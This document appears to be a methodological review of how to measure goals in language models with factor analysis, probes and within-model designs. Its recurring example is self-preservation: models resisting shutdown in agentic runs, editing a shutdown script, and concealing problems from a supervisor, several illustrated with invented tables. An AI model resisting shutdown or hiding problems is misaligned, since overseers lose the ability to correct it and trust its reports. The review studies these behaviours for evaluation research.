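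### Allowing neutral answers

A format that forces respondents to choose can also affect the results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured the stated preferences of 24 language models by asking them to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They inferred revealed preferences from the models' choices between two actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, then correlated the two rankings of values within each model. They sometimes let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends".

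| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Rose markedly overall; about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many language models |

Allowing neutral answers therefore strengthened the agreement in the abstract comparisons but weakened it in the dilemmas, probably because the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the abstract comparisons, this removed choices that the language models had made only because they had to. In the dilemmas, many models were neutral so often that few choices remained to rank the values by.

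A ranking based on few choices is unreliable, and unreliable rankings correlate weakly even if they reflect the same values. The near-zero correlations are therefore poor evidence that stated and revealed values are separate. Some of the negative correlations may be due to chance, because with only 16 values to rank, two unrelated rankings would correlate between about −.50 and .50 in 95% of cases.

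The relationship between capability and consistency also depended on the protocol. Among 16 language models with a capability score, more capable models had more consistent stated and revealed preferences when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of .58, *p* = .02). When all comparisons forced a choice, the correlation was −.20 and not significant.

Neutrality could be a disposition or an artefact. A language model may answer "depends" to a moral dilemma because it has considered the question, or because it learned in training to use that phrase on sensitive topics. One test would be to score neutrality separately and check whether models that often answer "depends" also stop to ask a human for guidance in agentic tasks. If they do, dropping their neutral answers would discard information about how they behave.

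Sometimes the questions create a gap between the principles a language model states and the decisions it makes. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) used forced choices to compare the two. In one pair of prompts, the first asks whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. The second tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and asks which of two women he likes. A model could answer that people generally care more about looks and still pick the higher earner for Peter without contradicting itself.

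### Predicting behaviour outside the method

A component that appears only in questionnaires could still reflect a disposition that affects behaviour elsewhere. Suppose some language models report much less shutdown avoidance than their agentic behaviour suggests. If they have only learned a way of answering questionnaires, the size of the understatement should not predict anything they do in other settings. If they tend to conceal things, the size of the understatement should predict, for example, how often they leave problems out of their reports to a supervisor.

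To test this, a researcher can correlate questionnaire scores (Q) with concealment (C) while controlling for shutdown avoidance in agentic tasks (A):

partial correlation = (*r*QC − *r*QA × *r*AC) / √[(1 − *r*QA²) × (1 − *r*AC²)]

Suppose questionnaire scores for shutdown avoidance correlate at −.40 with concealment and at .30 with agentic shutdown avoidance, and those two behaviours correlate at .20. The partial correlation between questionnaire scores and concealment, controlling for agentic shutdown avoidance, is (−.40 − .06) / √(.91 × .96) = −.49. Among language models that avoid shutdown equally often, those that report less avoidance tend to conceal more. This would be evidence of a disposition to conceal, though a researcher measuring shutdown avoidance might still treat it as a nuisance.

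The outside measure has to differ enough from the questionnaire that the same response habit doesn't affect both. In the Norwegian study of self-esteem, the two-factor version correlated somewhat more strongly with life satisfaction and self-efficacy. But psychologists usually measure both with questionnaires too, so a shared response habit could have produced part of the correlation. Contreras used human ratings of ordinary responses, which are a better criterion for language models.

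Failing to predict an outside measure is weaker evidence than succeeding, because the measure may be unreliable or the tasks may give the disposition no chance to appear. For instance, a language model cannot conceal a problem from its supervisor if nothing goes wrong.

### From one self-report axis to two

Changing a language model's training can show whether two components vary separately. The most extensive evidence of this kind concerns how models describe their own experiences, not their goals.

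In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, first released in May 2026, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 language models and reduced each questionnaire to a single score. One principal component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in these scores, and the next for 12.0%. Combining items into questionnaire scores makes a common component look larger. In a later analysis of the individual items, the first component accounted for only 19.2%.

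The component seemed to reflect how readily a language model claims to have experiences. Asking the models to answer as a typical person made them disagree less on many items, and a score based on those items correlated at .86 with the component. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis judged what each item implied about a respondent. Items that described inner life were associated with higher scores on the component, and items with socially desirable content were associated with lower scores. Together, the six properties they rated explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component, so its meaning remained partly unclear.

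One axis with two ingredients might be a mixture of two constructs. Plisiecki and colleagues re-examined the original answers and found two reproducible dimensions, which became the two constructs described earlier. Below, "distress scale" refers to the items about distress, personal flaws and an ambition to gain power, and "warmth scale" refers to those about warmth, absorption and meaning.

The researchers then tested the split with new data in a study released in July 2026. They gave original items, paraphrases and new items to the 41 language models from the first study that were still available. As reported earlier, scores correlated at .84 for the same construct and .27 for different ones. In each set, between 83% and 100% of the distress items and between 54% and 96% of the warmth items loaded on the expected factor. The two dimensions therefore do not depend on particular sentences,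 although this part of the study used no new language models.

### What training changed

The second part of the July study included 206 open-weight language models, among them 67 pairs of a base checkpoint and its post-trained version. A base checkpoint has learned only to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. After post-training, warmth scores rose by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 62 of the 67 pairs, while distress scores rose by an average of only .04.

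The average change in distress was small, but individual changes ranged from −.39 to +.41. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, the score fell from .47 to .08. Across the 67 pairs, changes in the two scales correlated at .26, and at −.03 after controlling for changes in how often the language model agreed with opposite statements. Distress scores were unrelated to the number of parameters in base checkpoints (.11), but larger post-trained language models scored lower (−.42). The researchers had not predicted this last result.

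If both scales measured one construct equally well, training should have moved them together. There is fairly strong evidence that it did not, but three problems make the size of each change uncertain.

The comparison within pairs combines the effects of post-training and response format. Base checkpoints cannot follow a chat format reliably, so the researchers forced them to output one of the numbers on the response scale. Most post-trained versions answered in a chat format and could refuse.

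Comparing average scores also requires scalar invariance, which means equal item intercepts as well as equal loadings. Plisiecki and colleagues rejected equal loadings between base and post-trained language models, mainly because of the distress scale. The warmth scale had similar loadings in both groups, and they conclude that the rise in warmth scores rests on comparable measurement. But similar loadings do not guarantee equal intercepts, so post-training could have raised agreement with some warmth items for reasons other than greater warmth.

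The third problem is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Each scale has 20 forward-keyed and 4 reverse-keyed items, so the effect of this tendency on the score only partly cancels out. If a language model's agreement with every statement rises by some amount, its score rises by (20 − 4) / 24 = 67% of that amount.

The results for the distress scale suggest that this happened. After post-training, scores rose by .09 to .20 on every group of forward-keyed items and fell by .22 on the reverse-keyed items, which are about staying calm and following rules. A lower score on reverse-keyed items means more agreement, so the post-trained versions agreed more with both the statements of distress and the statements of calm.

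The equations of Meyer and colleagues give a rough estimate of the consequences. The overall rise of .04 implies that agreement with the forward-keyed items rose by about .09. Agreement with the reverse-keyed items rose by .22. Half the sum of these changes is a rise of about .16 in general agreement, and half the difference is a fall of about .07 in the distress trait. A balanced scale might therefore have shown distress falling slightly instead of rising.

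If the habit affected the warmth items equally, it would account for about .67 × .16 = .11 of their .20 rise. This estimate is rough because following rules is not the exact opposite of feeling overwhelmed, and developers may specifically train assistants to say they are calm and obedient. But even after subtracting .11, the warmth scale would still have risen while the distress scale fell.

### Two constructs or two response policies

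The correlations alone leave it unclear how separate the scales are. A two-factor model fitted the larger sample better than a one-factor model (CFI .90 against .87), but it estimated the correlation between the factors at .83. The scale scores correlated at only .36, or about .45 after correcting for unreliability. The habit of agreeing may explain much of the overlap, though the researchers measured it with only four items. In the base checkpoints, both sets of items loaded on a single factor. Post-training seems to have produced the two distinct dimensions, and other kinds of training might produce different ones.

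The distress scale appears to measure something more specific than a response bias. In the first part of the July study, the quarter of language models with the lowest distress scores agreed with distress items at an average of .19 when answering as themselves and .47 when answering as a typical person. In the highest quarter, the averages were .54 as themselves and .58 as a typical person. The low scorers can evidently agree with distress items but tend not to when answering as themselves.

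Plisiecki and colleagues interpret such answers as response policies shaped by training. Unlike a preference for high numbers, a response policy depends on what the item is about and whom it describes, so it would pass a reversal test, as a trait would. But it might affect only what a language model claims about itself. The researchers say it is an open question whether the training that lowers distress scores changes behaviour more widely.

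Their data cannot answer that question because the original items, the paraphrases, the new items and the answers given as a typical person are all self-report ratings of statements. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, so the .84 is closer to a reliability than to evidence of convergent validity. The training results make it likely that there are two components rather than one, but two response policies could also move separately during training. The data best support the conclusion that post-training shapes at least two policies for self-description, which may or may not correspond to wider dispositions.

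A similar experiment on shutdown avoidance would have to include behaviour. Researchers could take several open-weight language models and train one copy of each to deny shutdown avoidance on a balanced set of rated statements. They could train a second copy to accept shutdown in agentic tasks, and a third on unrelated material for the same number of steps. All the copies would then answer new questionnaire items and complete new agentic tasks.

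If the first kind of training changed only the answers and the second changed only the behaviour, the measures would depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. If each changed both, a common disposition would be more plausible, although the effects of training can also spread through a general tendency to do what the developer seems to want. Tests of an unrelated goal, such as winning user approval, would help to detect this tendency. A change in shutdown avoidance without a change in approval-seeking would be better evidence of a specific goal than a change in both.

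## Differences between models and structure within one model

The experiment proposed above would alter one language model and check which of its measures change. Most factor analyses so far have instead compared many language models, so their factors describe how models differ from one another. These factors do not show whether any single model has one goal, several or none.

Questionnaire and agentic scores for shutdown avoidance could load on one factor across 50 language models even if unrelated mechanisms produced the two scores inside each model. This would happen if developers who train their models to accept shutdown in conversation also tend to train them, separately, to accept it in agentic tasks. The shared factor is therefore not enough to show that each model contains one goal that produces both its answers and its actions.

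### Two structures behind one correlation

The table shows four invented language models in four contexts. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questionnaire answers that favour staying in operation, and the second is the percentage of agentic runs in which the language model resists shutdown.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model W | 10 / 10 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 10 | 30 / 30 | 20 / 20 |
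| Language model X | 30 / 30 | 30 / 50 | 50 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 |
| Language model Y | 50 / 50 | 50 / 70 | 70 / 50 | 70 / 70 | 60 / 60 |
| Language model Z | 70 / 70 | 70 / 90 | 90 / 70 | 90 / 90 | 80 / 80 |

The two measures correlate perfectly across the four language models in any one context, but have zero correlation across the four contexts within any one language model. The questionnaire shows which language models resist shutdown most, but not in which contexts any of them will resist it.

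The reverse happens if the rows are contexts and the columns are language models. The two measures then correlate perfectly across contexts within each language model, but have zero correlation across language models in each context. A researcher who compared language models would conclude that the measures are unrelated, even though every context that raises one also raises the other.

A two-level analysis separates these patterns by splitting each score into three parts:

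score = overall average + (language model's average − overall average) + (score in this context − language model's average)

If every language model faces the same number of contexts, the covariances add up:

total covariance = between-model covariance + within-model covariance

Variances add up in the same way.

| | Between | Within | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original table** | | | |
| Variance of each measure | 500 | 100 | 600 |
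| Covariance | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0 | .83 |
| **Rows and columns swapped** | | | |
| Variance of each measure | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Covariance | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Correlation | 0 | 1 | .83 |

A researcher who pooled all 16 pairs of scores would find a correlation of .83 in both cases.

Averaging over contexts does not always isolate the between-model part. Suppose each language model in the swapped case faced its own random sample of four contexts. The averages would keep a quarter of the within-model variance and covariance, or 125. They would correlate at 125 / (100 + 125) = .56, although the true between-model correlation is zero. Giving every language model the same contexts removes the problem here, because each context shifts all the models equally.

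The two correlations can have opposite signs. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the example of typing. People who type faster usually make fewer errors, because skilled typists are both quick and accurate, but any one person makes more errors when forced to type faster.

### The argument from psychology

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that a standard factor model provides almost no information about individual respondents. One reason is that its probabilities can be read in two ways. If a factor model implies a .70 probability of resisting shutdown for language models at a certain trait level, each of them might resist in 70% of runs, or 70% of them might always resist while the other 30% never do. Both readings predict the same data if researchers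 run each language model only once.

Local homogeneity is the assumption that the factor model that holds across respondents also holds within each respondent. The standard factor model does not include this assumption. Psychologists cannot test it directly in people, because they would have to ask someone the same question many times and erase the person's memory after each answer.

Borsboom and colleagues also accept that differences in a trait can cause differences in scores between respondents, but they reject the further claim that a respondent's trait level causes that respondent's answers. The factor model treats that level as a constant, and a constant cannot covary with anything. On their view, "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only means that less intelligent people score lower. Their description of how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2,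 3, 5, 8 includes perception, working memory, recall and a sudden insight into the rule, but no step for general intelligence. Similarly, an account of why a language model edited a shutdown script might describe how it read its instructions and what plan it made, without any step that corresponds to a shutdown-avoidance factor.

A good fit across respondents also doesn't make the same structure likely within each respondent. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which individuals followed models with different numbers of factors. Models with one or two factors fitted the data from any single time point very well, even when most individuals had a different structure. Borkenau and Ostendorf had 22 students rate their own daily state on 30 adjectives for 90 days, and found that the structure within individuals differed substantially from the Big Five structure across people.

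This leaves three possibilities for a trait such as shutdown avoidance:

- It is locally homogeneous if the same factor accounts for differences between language models and for changes within each of them.
- It is locally heterogeneous if the structure varies, so that answers and actions depend on one goal in some language models and on two in others.
- It is locally irrelevant if each language model's level is so stable that only random error varies within it.

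### When the two structures coincide

Peter Molenaar made the statistical version of the argument in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). It rests on ergodicity, a concept from statistical mechanics. A process is ergodic if following one respondent for a long time gives the same statistics as measuring many respondents once. In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015), Molenaar gives two conditions for a normally distributed process to be ergodic. It must be stationary, with constant averages, no cycles, and links between occasions that depend only on the time between them. It must also be homogeneous, so that every respondent follows exactly the same statistical model, with the same number of factors, loadings, error variances and factor correlations. If either condition fails, he argues, the structure of differences between respondents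 has no lawful relation to the structure of variation within one respondent.

Homogeneity also requires equal averages. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) illustrates this with an invented diary study in which everyone becomes less anxious by the same amount after a drink. But people who drink more are more anxious on average, so a survey on a single evening finds that drinking goes with more anxiety.

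Language models may come close to meeting the first condition. If the developer does not change the weights and every test starts a new conversation, a model does not learn or tire between tests. Language models clearly fail the second condition. Migliarini and colleagues measured widely different self-preservation rates across models, so the models do not share an average.

Studies of people suggest that patterns found across a group often fail to hold within individuals. *Ergodic subspace analysis* (von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle, 2020) reports that recent data do not generally support ergodicity, especially for cognitive variables. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) found that variance around the expected value was two to four times as large for individuals as for groups.

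### Replies to the argument

The title of a reply by Adolf and Fried, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, states its main objection. For instance, two measures could correlate at .60 across language models and also at .60 across contexts within each model, even though the models have different averages. The process would not be ergodic, but a researcher could still correctly infer the within-model correlation from the between-model one. However, the researcher would not know the inference was correct without measuring both correlations.

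Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that direct statistical inference from one level to the other is generally impossible, but argue that theories can connect the levels. For example, much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from comparing smokers with non-smokers, yet it supports a conclusion about what happens in a smoker's body. They recommend stating a theory formally enough to work out what it predicts at each level. One theory of shutdown avoidance might be that training sets the usual strength of a single goal, that higher stakes strengthen it, and that it affects both answers and actions. This theory predicts a positive correlation between answers and actions at both levels, so the clear absence of one at either level would count against it. A between-model correlation alone would be weak support, because it would also be expected if answers and actions were trained separately.

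Weinberger objects that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within at least one individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replies that a score on a latent variable only locates someone relative to a population. If John is one standard deviation above average in general intelligence, his score falls to zero if either his own ability drops or the population's average rises by that amount. Likewise, a language model's score for shutdown avoidance could fall without any change inside the model, because other developers released models that resist shutdown more. But Borsboom does not find it plausible or satisfying to treat latent variables as purely differences between respondents, and thinks this reading cannot justify how psychologists use their factors. Searching for the neural basis of a personality trait makes little sense if the trait exists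 only in comparisons between people, and neither does searching a language model's activations for a goal that exists only in comparisons between models.

### Factor analysis of one language model

Researchers can study structure within a single respondent using what the psychologist Raymond Cattell called P-technique. They measure the respondent on many occasions, correlate the indicators across occasions and factor-analyse the correlations. For a language model, the occasions would be contexts that differ in system prompt, task, tools and apparent stakes. In each context, the researcher would ask the model several questions about shutdown in some conversations and run several agentic scenarios in others.

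Suppose that, across contexts, any two questions or any two scenarios correlate at .64, and a question and a scenario correlate at .48. The questionnaire and agentic factors then correlate at .48 / .64 = .75 within this language model. When its answers become more favourable to staying in operation, its actions usually do too.

Measurements of a person on successive days are not independent, since yesterday's mood affects today's. Dynamic factor analysis handles this by letting a factor depend on its own earlier values. For language models, this is necessary only when the measurements come from successive stages of one long conversation. Ordinary factor analysis is enough if each context starts a new conversation.

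A two-level factor model fits one set of factors to the between-model covariances and another to the within-model covariances, and the number of factors can differ between levels. However, the standard version assumes the same within-model structure for every language model. If answers and actions correlated at .60 across contexts in half of the language models and at −.60 in the other half, the pooled correlation could be zero, which would describe none of them. Researchers should therefore analyse each language model separately before pooling.

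### What would count as one goal

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, considers a measure valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists in the system and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. If one goal underlies several measures within a language model, contexts that strengthen the goal should therefore raise scores on all of them.

Contexts can also affect the measures without affecting the goal, which the analysis has to allow for. A longer task gives a language model more chances to resist shutdown, which raises the agentic score alone and weakens the correlation between answers and actions. An instruction to put compliance with shutdown first may lower both scores and strengthen the correlation. Suppose answers and actions correlate at .60 across contexts, and each correlates at −.70 with the instruction's presence. After controlling for the instruction,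 the correlation is (.60 − .49) / (1 − .49) = .22, so most of the agreement came from the language model following the instruction in both settings.

Controlling for everything that differs between contexts could remove evidence of the goal. Higher stakes, for example, might raise both measures because they strengthen the goal. Subtracting the average score of other language models in each context has the same problem, because it would also remove any strengthening of the goal that all the models share. It is better to decide in advance which features of a context should affect the goal and which should affect only a method.

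The researcher can also check the measures against a second goal, such as approval-seeking, measured in the same contexts. The two measures of shutdown avoidance should correlate more strongly with each other across contexts than either does with approval-seeking. This is Campbell and Fiske's comparison, with contexts in place of respondents.

Measures of a goal can correlate weakly across contexts even when the model has that goal. If a language model had an equally strong goal of avoiding shutdown in every context, only method effects and random error would make its scores vary. The factor analysis would then miss the goal, even though a perfectly stable goal is the clearest case of a lasting tendency. To detect it, researchers would have to change the goal's strength, by training or by intervening on activations, and check whether all the measures change with it.

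### Resets, random words and personas

Language models remove the main practical obstacle to this kind of research. Each new conversation starts with no memory of earlier tests, a condition psychologists can only imagine for people, so researchers can repeat a test thousands of times under identical conditions. They can then tell whether every model in a group resists in 70% of runs, or 70% of the models always resist and the rest never do. They can also give exact copies of one model different contexts at the same time, so the order of the contexts can't affect the results.

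However, repeated runs of one prompt are not separate occasions in Cattell's sense. The weights and the input are the same, so the outputs differ only because the language model picks its words partly at random. If a researcher paired the first questionnaire run with the first agentic run, the second with the second, and so on, the pairing would be arbitrary and the expected correlation would be zero, whatever the language model's goals.

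Researchers should instead average the runs within each context and then correlate the averages. If a language model resists in 30% of 100 runs, the standard error of that rate is about 4.6 percentage points, and with 1,000 runs it is about 1.4. But 1,000 runs in each of ten contexts still give only ten pairs of averages to correlate.

A language model's random word choices can become real differences in state during a conversation, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. A model that happens to write early on that it dislikes being replaced may answer and act accordingly from then on. Measuring both its answers and its actions in that conversation would capture the link between them, but would also introduce the carry-over that Kocielnik and colleagues found for sycophancy.

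Prompts can also give a language model a persona. If one context tells it to play a machine that fears death and another tells it to play an obedient assistant, its answers and actions will probably change together. As with the personas that Zhang and colleagues studied, this correlation would not show that the language model has a goal of its own. Contexts should therefore vary the situation without telling the language model what character to play.

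Lin describes research in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had expressed. Researchers therefore need to test each context with several wordings, so that they do not mistake an effect of labels for a change in the goal.

### Why probes favour comparisons within one model

Probe readings have no common scale across language models, because they depend on how large a model's activations are, which layer the researcher chose and which texts the probe was trained on. A reading of 2 in one model need not indicate a stronger representation than a reading of 1 in another.

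Suppose three language models resist shutdown in 10%, 30% and 50% of runs, and their average probe readings are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between resistance rate and average reading across the three is 1. If the third language model's activations were a tenth as large, with nothing else changed, its average reading would be 0.3 and the correlation would be −.41. Correlations across contexts within each language model would stay the same, because multiplying all its readings by a positive constant does not affect them.

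Standardizing the readings within each language model would set every average to zero, so the averages could not be compared. Researchers could instead scale each language model's readings using the same reference texts, setting zero at its average reading for neutral texts and one at its average for texts that clearly express shutdown avoidance. But this works only if the texts evoke the concept equally strongly in every language model, which is itself an assumption of measurement invariance.

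A researcher can avoid the problem by correlating probe readings with answers and actions across contexts within each language model, then comparing the correlations, which have no units. Anthropic computed such within-model correlations between emotion probe readings and Claude Mythos 5's ratings of its circumstances.

### Stated interests and choices in three Claude models

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025), a study from AI welfare research, is a partial example of a within-model design, though it concerns preferences about topics rather than goals. It compared three Claude models' stated preferences for discussion topics with their choices of what to read. Tagliabue and Dung first gave each model three open-ended prompts, 100 times each, and extracted the most frequent themes from its responses. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness,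 for example, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI and creativity.

Each language model then explored a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's stated interests, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism. The researchers shuffled the rooms between sessions and showed the model the opening words of every letter before it began.

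There were ten sessions under each of three conditions, or 90 in all. In the first condition, the language model explored freely. In the second, entering the preferred room cost 20 coins and entering the room with criticism cost 2. In the third, the preferred room paid 2 coins and the room with criticism paid 20. The prices and payments began after four letters. The table shows the average share of letters that came from the preferred room, which would be 25% if a language model read equally from all four rooms.

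| Language model | Free exploration | Preferred room costs most | Preferred room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When exploration was free, two of the three language models therefore made choices that matched their stated interests. Opus 4 largely kept its preference when acting on it became expensive, while Sonnet 4 mostly lost its preference.

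Tagliabue and Dung describe these results as reliable correlations between stated preferences and behaviour, but they report no coefficient. They measured each language model's stated interests only once, before the sessions, so those interests could not be correlated with the model's choices across the three conditions. Three language models from one developer are also too few for a between-model correlation. A full within-model test would require asking each model about the topics again under each condition, in separate conversations, and checking whether its stated and chosen preferences changed together.

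The coins may also have affected the measure directly. The language models paid or earned coins for entering a room, not for reading, and some repeatedly entered the best-paid room without opening a letter. Sonnet 4 often did not understand that it could keep reading after paying once. Its fall from 55% to 28% may therefore reflect confusion about the rules as well as a weak preference.

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave the same three language models and an open-weight one a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, with each item in a new conversation. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. Asking for the answer in a code block raised Opus 4's average from 178 to 204, although its scores had a standard deviation of less than 5 across repetitions. The same request changed Sonnet 3.7's average by less than 3 points, but putting an unrelated dialogue before each item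 raised Sonnet's average from 210 to 253. Answers within each condition were still mostly consistent with one another.

Some philosophers take such shifts as support for the view that each conversation creates a distinct individual. On that view, each new context would involve a new respondent rather than the same one in a different state, and a correlation across contexts would again describe differences between individuals. The experiment did not measure behaviour under the same prompt changes, so it cannot show whether the shifts extended beyond self-report.

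## How many language models and contexts a study needs

A study of goals samples language models, contexts, wordings and repeated runs. A large sample of one can't make up for a small sample of another, because each supports a different generalization.

| Sample | What a larger sample makes more certain |
|---|---|
| Language models | Whether language models that score high on one measure also score high on another |
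| Contexts | Whether a language model's average score would hold in new situations |
| Wordings | Whether a score would survive rephrasing |
| Runs | How often a language model gives a certain response to one exact prompt |

Suppose questionnaire and agentic scores for shutdown avoidance correlate at .30 across language models. With 25 language models, as in Contreras's study, the 95% confidence interval is about −.11 to .62. With 134, as in the factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, it is .14 to .45. Extra runs reduce attenuation, but the interval for 25 language models would be this wide even if every score were perfectly reliable, because there would still be only 25 pairs.

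Counting 40 runs of each language model as separate respondents would make the sample appear to be 1,000 and shrink the interval to between .24 and .36. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), Lin calls this pseudoreplication and warns that it inflates the effective sample size, because all of a model's runs come from the same network.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 60,112 scored evaluations, but from only six language models on four safety benchmarks. The estimated reliability of a composite safety score was .251, with an interval from 0 to .879, which is too wide to show whether the composite is worthless or very good.

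Intervals can also look precise because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of language models and prompts. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, ran 12 language models 100 times on each of ten prompts. Differences between language models accounted for 40.9% of the variance in originality, with an interval from 40.3% to 41.6%. That interval comes from resampling runs within each combination of language model and prompt, so it describes only these 12 language models and ten prompts. If language models were independent and their scores normally distributed, the interval for a variance estimated from 12 of them would run from about half the estimate to nearly three times the estimate.

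Small samples of wordings have the same problem. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated 200 studies in which an AI judge scored responses under three phrasings of its instructions. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores' estimated dependability were .667 and .988. In an earlier pilot, the judge had a test-retest coefficient of 1.000 because it gave identical scores on both runs, but a consistently bad judge would have had the same coefficient.

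### Sample sizes for factor models

Simulations give a rough idea of how many respondents a factor model needs.

| Type of factor model | Simulated respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trait-method, with one method as the reference | 250 or 1,000 | The correct version converged more than 99% of the time |
| Confirmatory, with one to three factors | 100, 300 or 500 | 98% usable solutions with one factor, 88% with three |
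| Exploratory bifactor | 10, 20, 30 or 50 | About 80% impossible solutions with 10 respondents, 20% with 20, none with 30 or more |

The trait-method result comes from Geiser and colleagues, and it does not extend to the correlated-methods version, which often failed at the same sample sizes. *Recovery of Weak Factor Loadings When Adding the Mean Structure* is the source of the results for one to three factors. The bifactor results come from Jung, Seo and Park (2020), in *Regularized Exploratory Bifactor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes*. They also tested a regularized version, which pulls unstable estimates towards more plausible values. It recovered the true pattern of loadings fairly well with 30 or more respondents, though the simulated data lacked the minor extra factors that real data usually have. Confirmatory bifactor models need more respondents, but about 500 are often enough.

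The number of language models an invariance test needs depends on the size of the violation. In the earlier example, a mismatch added 4 to chi-square with 50 language models. A test of three constraints has an 80% chance of detecting a mismatch that adds about 10.9 to chi-square, so a study would need about 50 × 10.9 / 4 = 136 language models to have that chance of detecting this one.

Comparing entries in a multitrait-multimethod matrix takes fewer language models than fitting a full factor model. In the invented method-bias case, correlations averaged .50 between different goals measured by the same method and .30 between measurements of the same goal by different methods. With three goals, three methods and *N* independent language models, the difference between these averages has a standard error of roughly √(.46 / *N*), if scores are normally distributed. With 25 models, the 95% interval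 around the difference of .20 runs from −.06 to .46. A study needs about 90 models to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

All these numbers assume independent respondents, and language models are not independent.

### Related language models

Many language models are fine-tunes of the same base model, so they start from identical weights. Some are trained on the outputs of another language model, which is called distillation, and different developers may post-train on the same public data. A habit of denying any wish to survive could spread by any of these routes, and a researcher would then count one training decision many times.

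Linguists have the same problem with human languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) examined an apparent correlation between how many speakers a language has and how many distinct sounds it uses. Among individual languages, the correlation disappeared once the analysis accounted for their shared ancestry.

The design effect is the factor by which relatedness reduces the information in a sample:

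design effect = 1 + (family size − 1) × within-family correlation

The within-family correlation is the share of the variance in scores that is due to differences between families. Suppose a study tests 200 language models in 25 families of eight, and the within-family correlation is .5. The design effect is 1 + 7 × .5 = 4.5, so the sample is about as informative as 200 / 4.5 = 44 independent language models. The interval around a correlation of .30 then runs from about .00 to .55, whereas with 200 independent models it would run from .17 to .42.

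Adding more language models from the same families hardly helps. With 16 per family, the total doubles to 400 but the effective number rises only to 47, and it can never exceed 25 / .5 = 50 however large the families get. Doubling the number of families instead raises it to 89. A researcher would need 900 language models in families of eight to match 200 independent respondents.

The formula is exact for averages. For a correlation between two unrelated scores, it should use the product of their within-family correlations, which is .25 here and gives an effective number of about 73. For correlations, 44 is therefore a conservative estimate.

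Nobody has a good estimate of the within-family correlation for goals. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compared the preferences of Llama 3.1 70B with those of Hermes 3, which was built on the same base weights. Their rankings of 15 outcomes, including shutdown, correlated at only .05, while Llama's correlated at .60 with DeepSeek's. Post-training may have overridden the effect of the shared weights, but only 37% of Hermes's answers were usable, so its ranking may have been mostly noise.

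It is also unclear what should count as a family. On the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed, the contributor explained about 9% of the variance in scores and the architecture about 4%, so grouping by architecture alone would miss some of the dependence. *LLM DNA* (2025) instead built a family tree of 305 language models from their behaviour, which can reveal connections that developers have not documented. A researcher who does this should build the tree from behaviour unrelated to the goals in the study. Otherwise, two unrelated language models with similar goals could end up in the same family.

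A bias that all language models share equally would not show up in correlations between them, however many a researcher tested. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of school lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with human experts, which Hardy and Kim attribute mainly to common pretraining.

### What the remedies can do

Researchers can account for relatedness in several ways:

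- **Family-level resampling** draws whole families at random, with replacement, and repeats the analysis thousands of times. The spread of the results gives an interval that reflects the number of families. With only a handful of families, the interval tends to be too narrow.
- **Leaving a family out** shows whether a result depends on one developer. Contreras's verbosity factor, for example, changed considerably without OpenAI's language models.
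- **Random effects** add a term for each family to the statistical model, which separates correlations between families from correlations within them.
- **Regularized estimation** makes factor models more stable in small samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models in half and picked the 25 test items that best separated the language models in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discriminating power on one benchmark and 38% on another. With regularization, they kept 68% and 76%.

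Random effects are particularly useful for studying goals because they can separate correlations between model families from correlations within them. If models' answers about shutdown and their actions around it correlate between families but not within them, the developers' training priorities may be the only link. A correlation within families is somewhat better evidence of a common mechanism.

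Regularization does not correct for relatedness among language models. If 100 models learned the same habit from one dataset, a regularized factor model would estimate that habit more stably but still count it as 100 independent observations.

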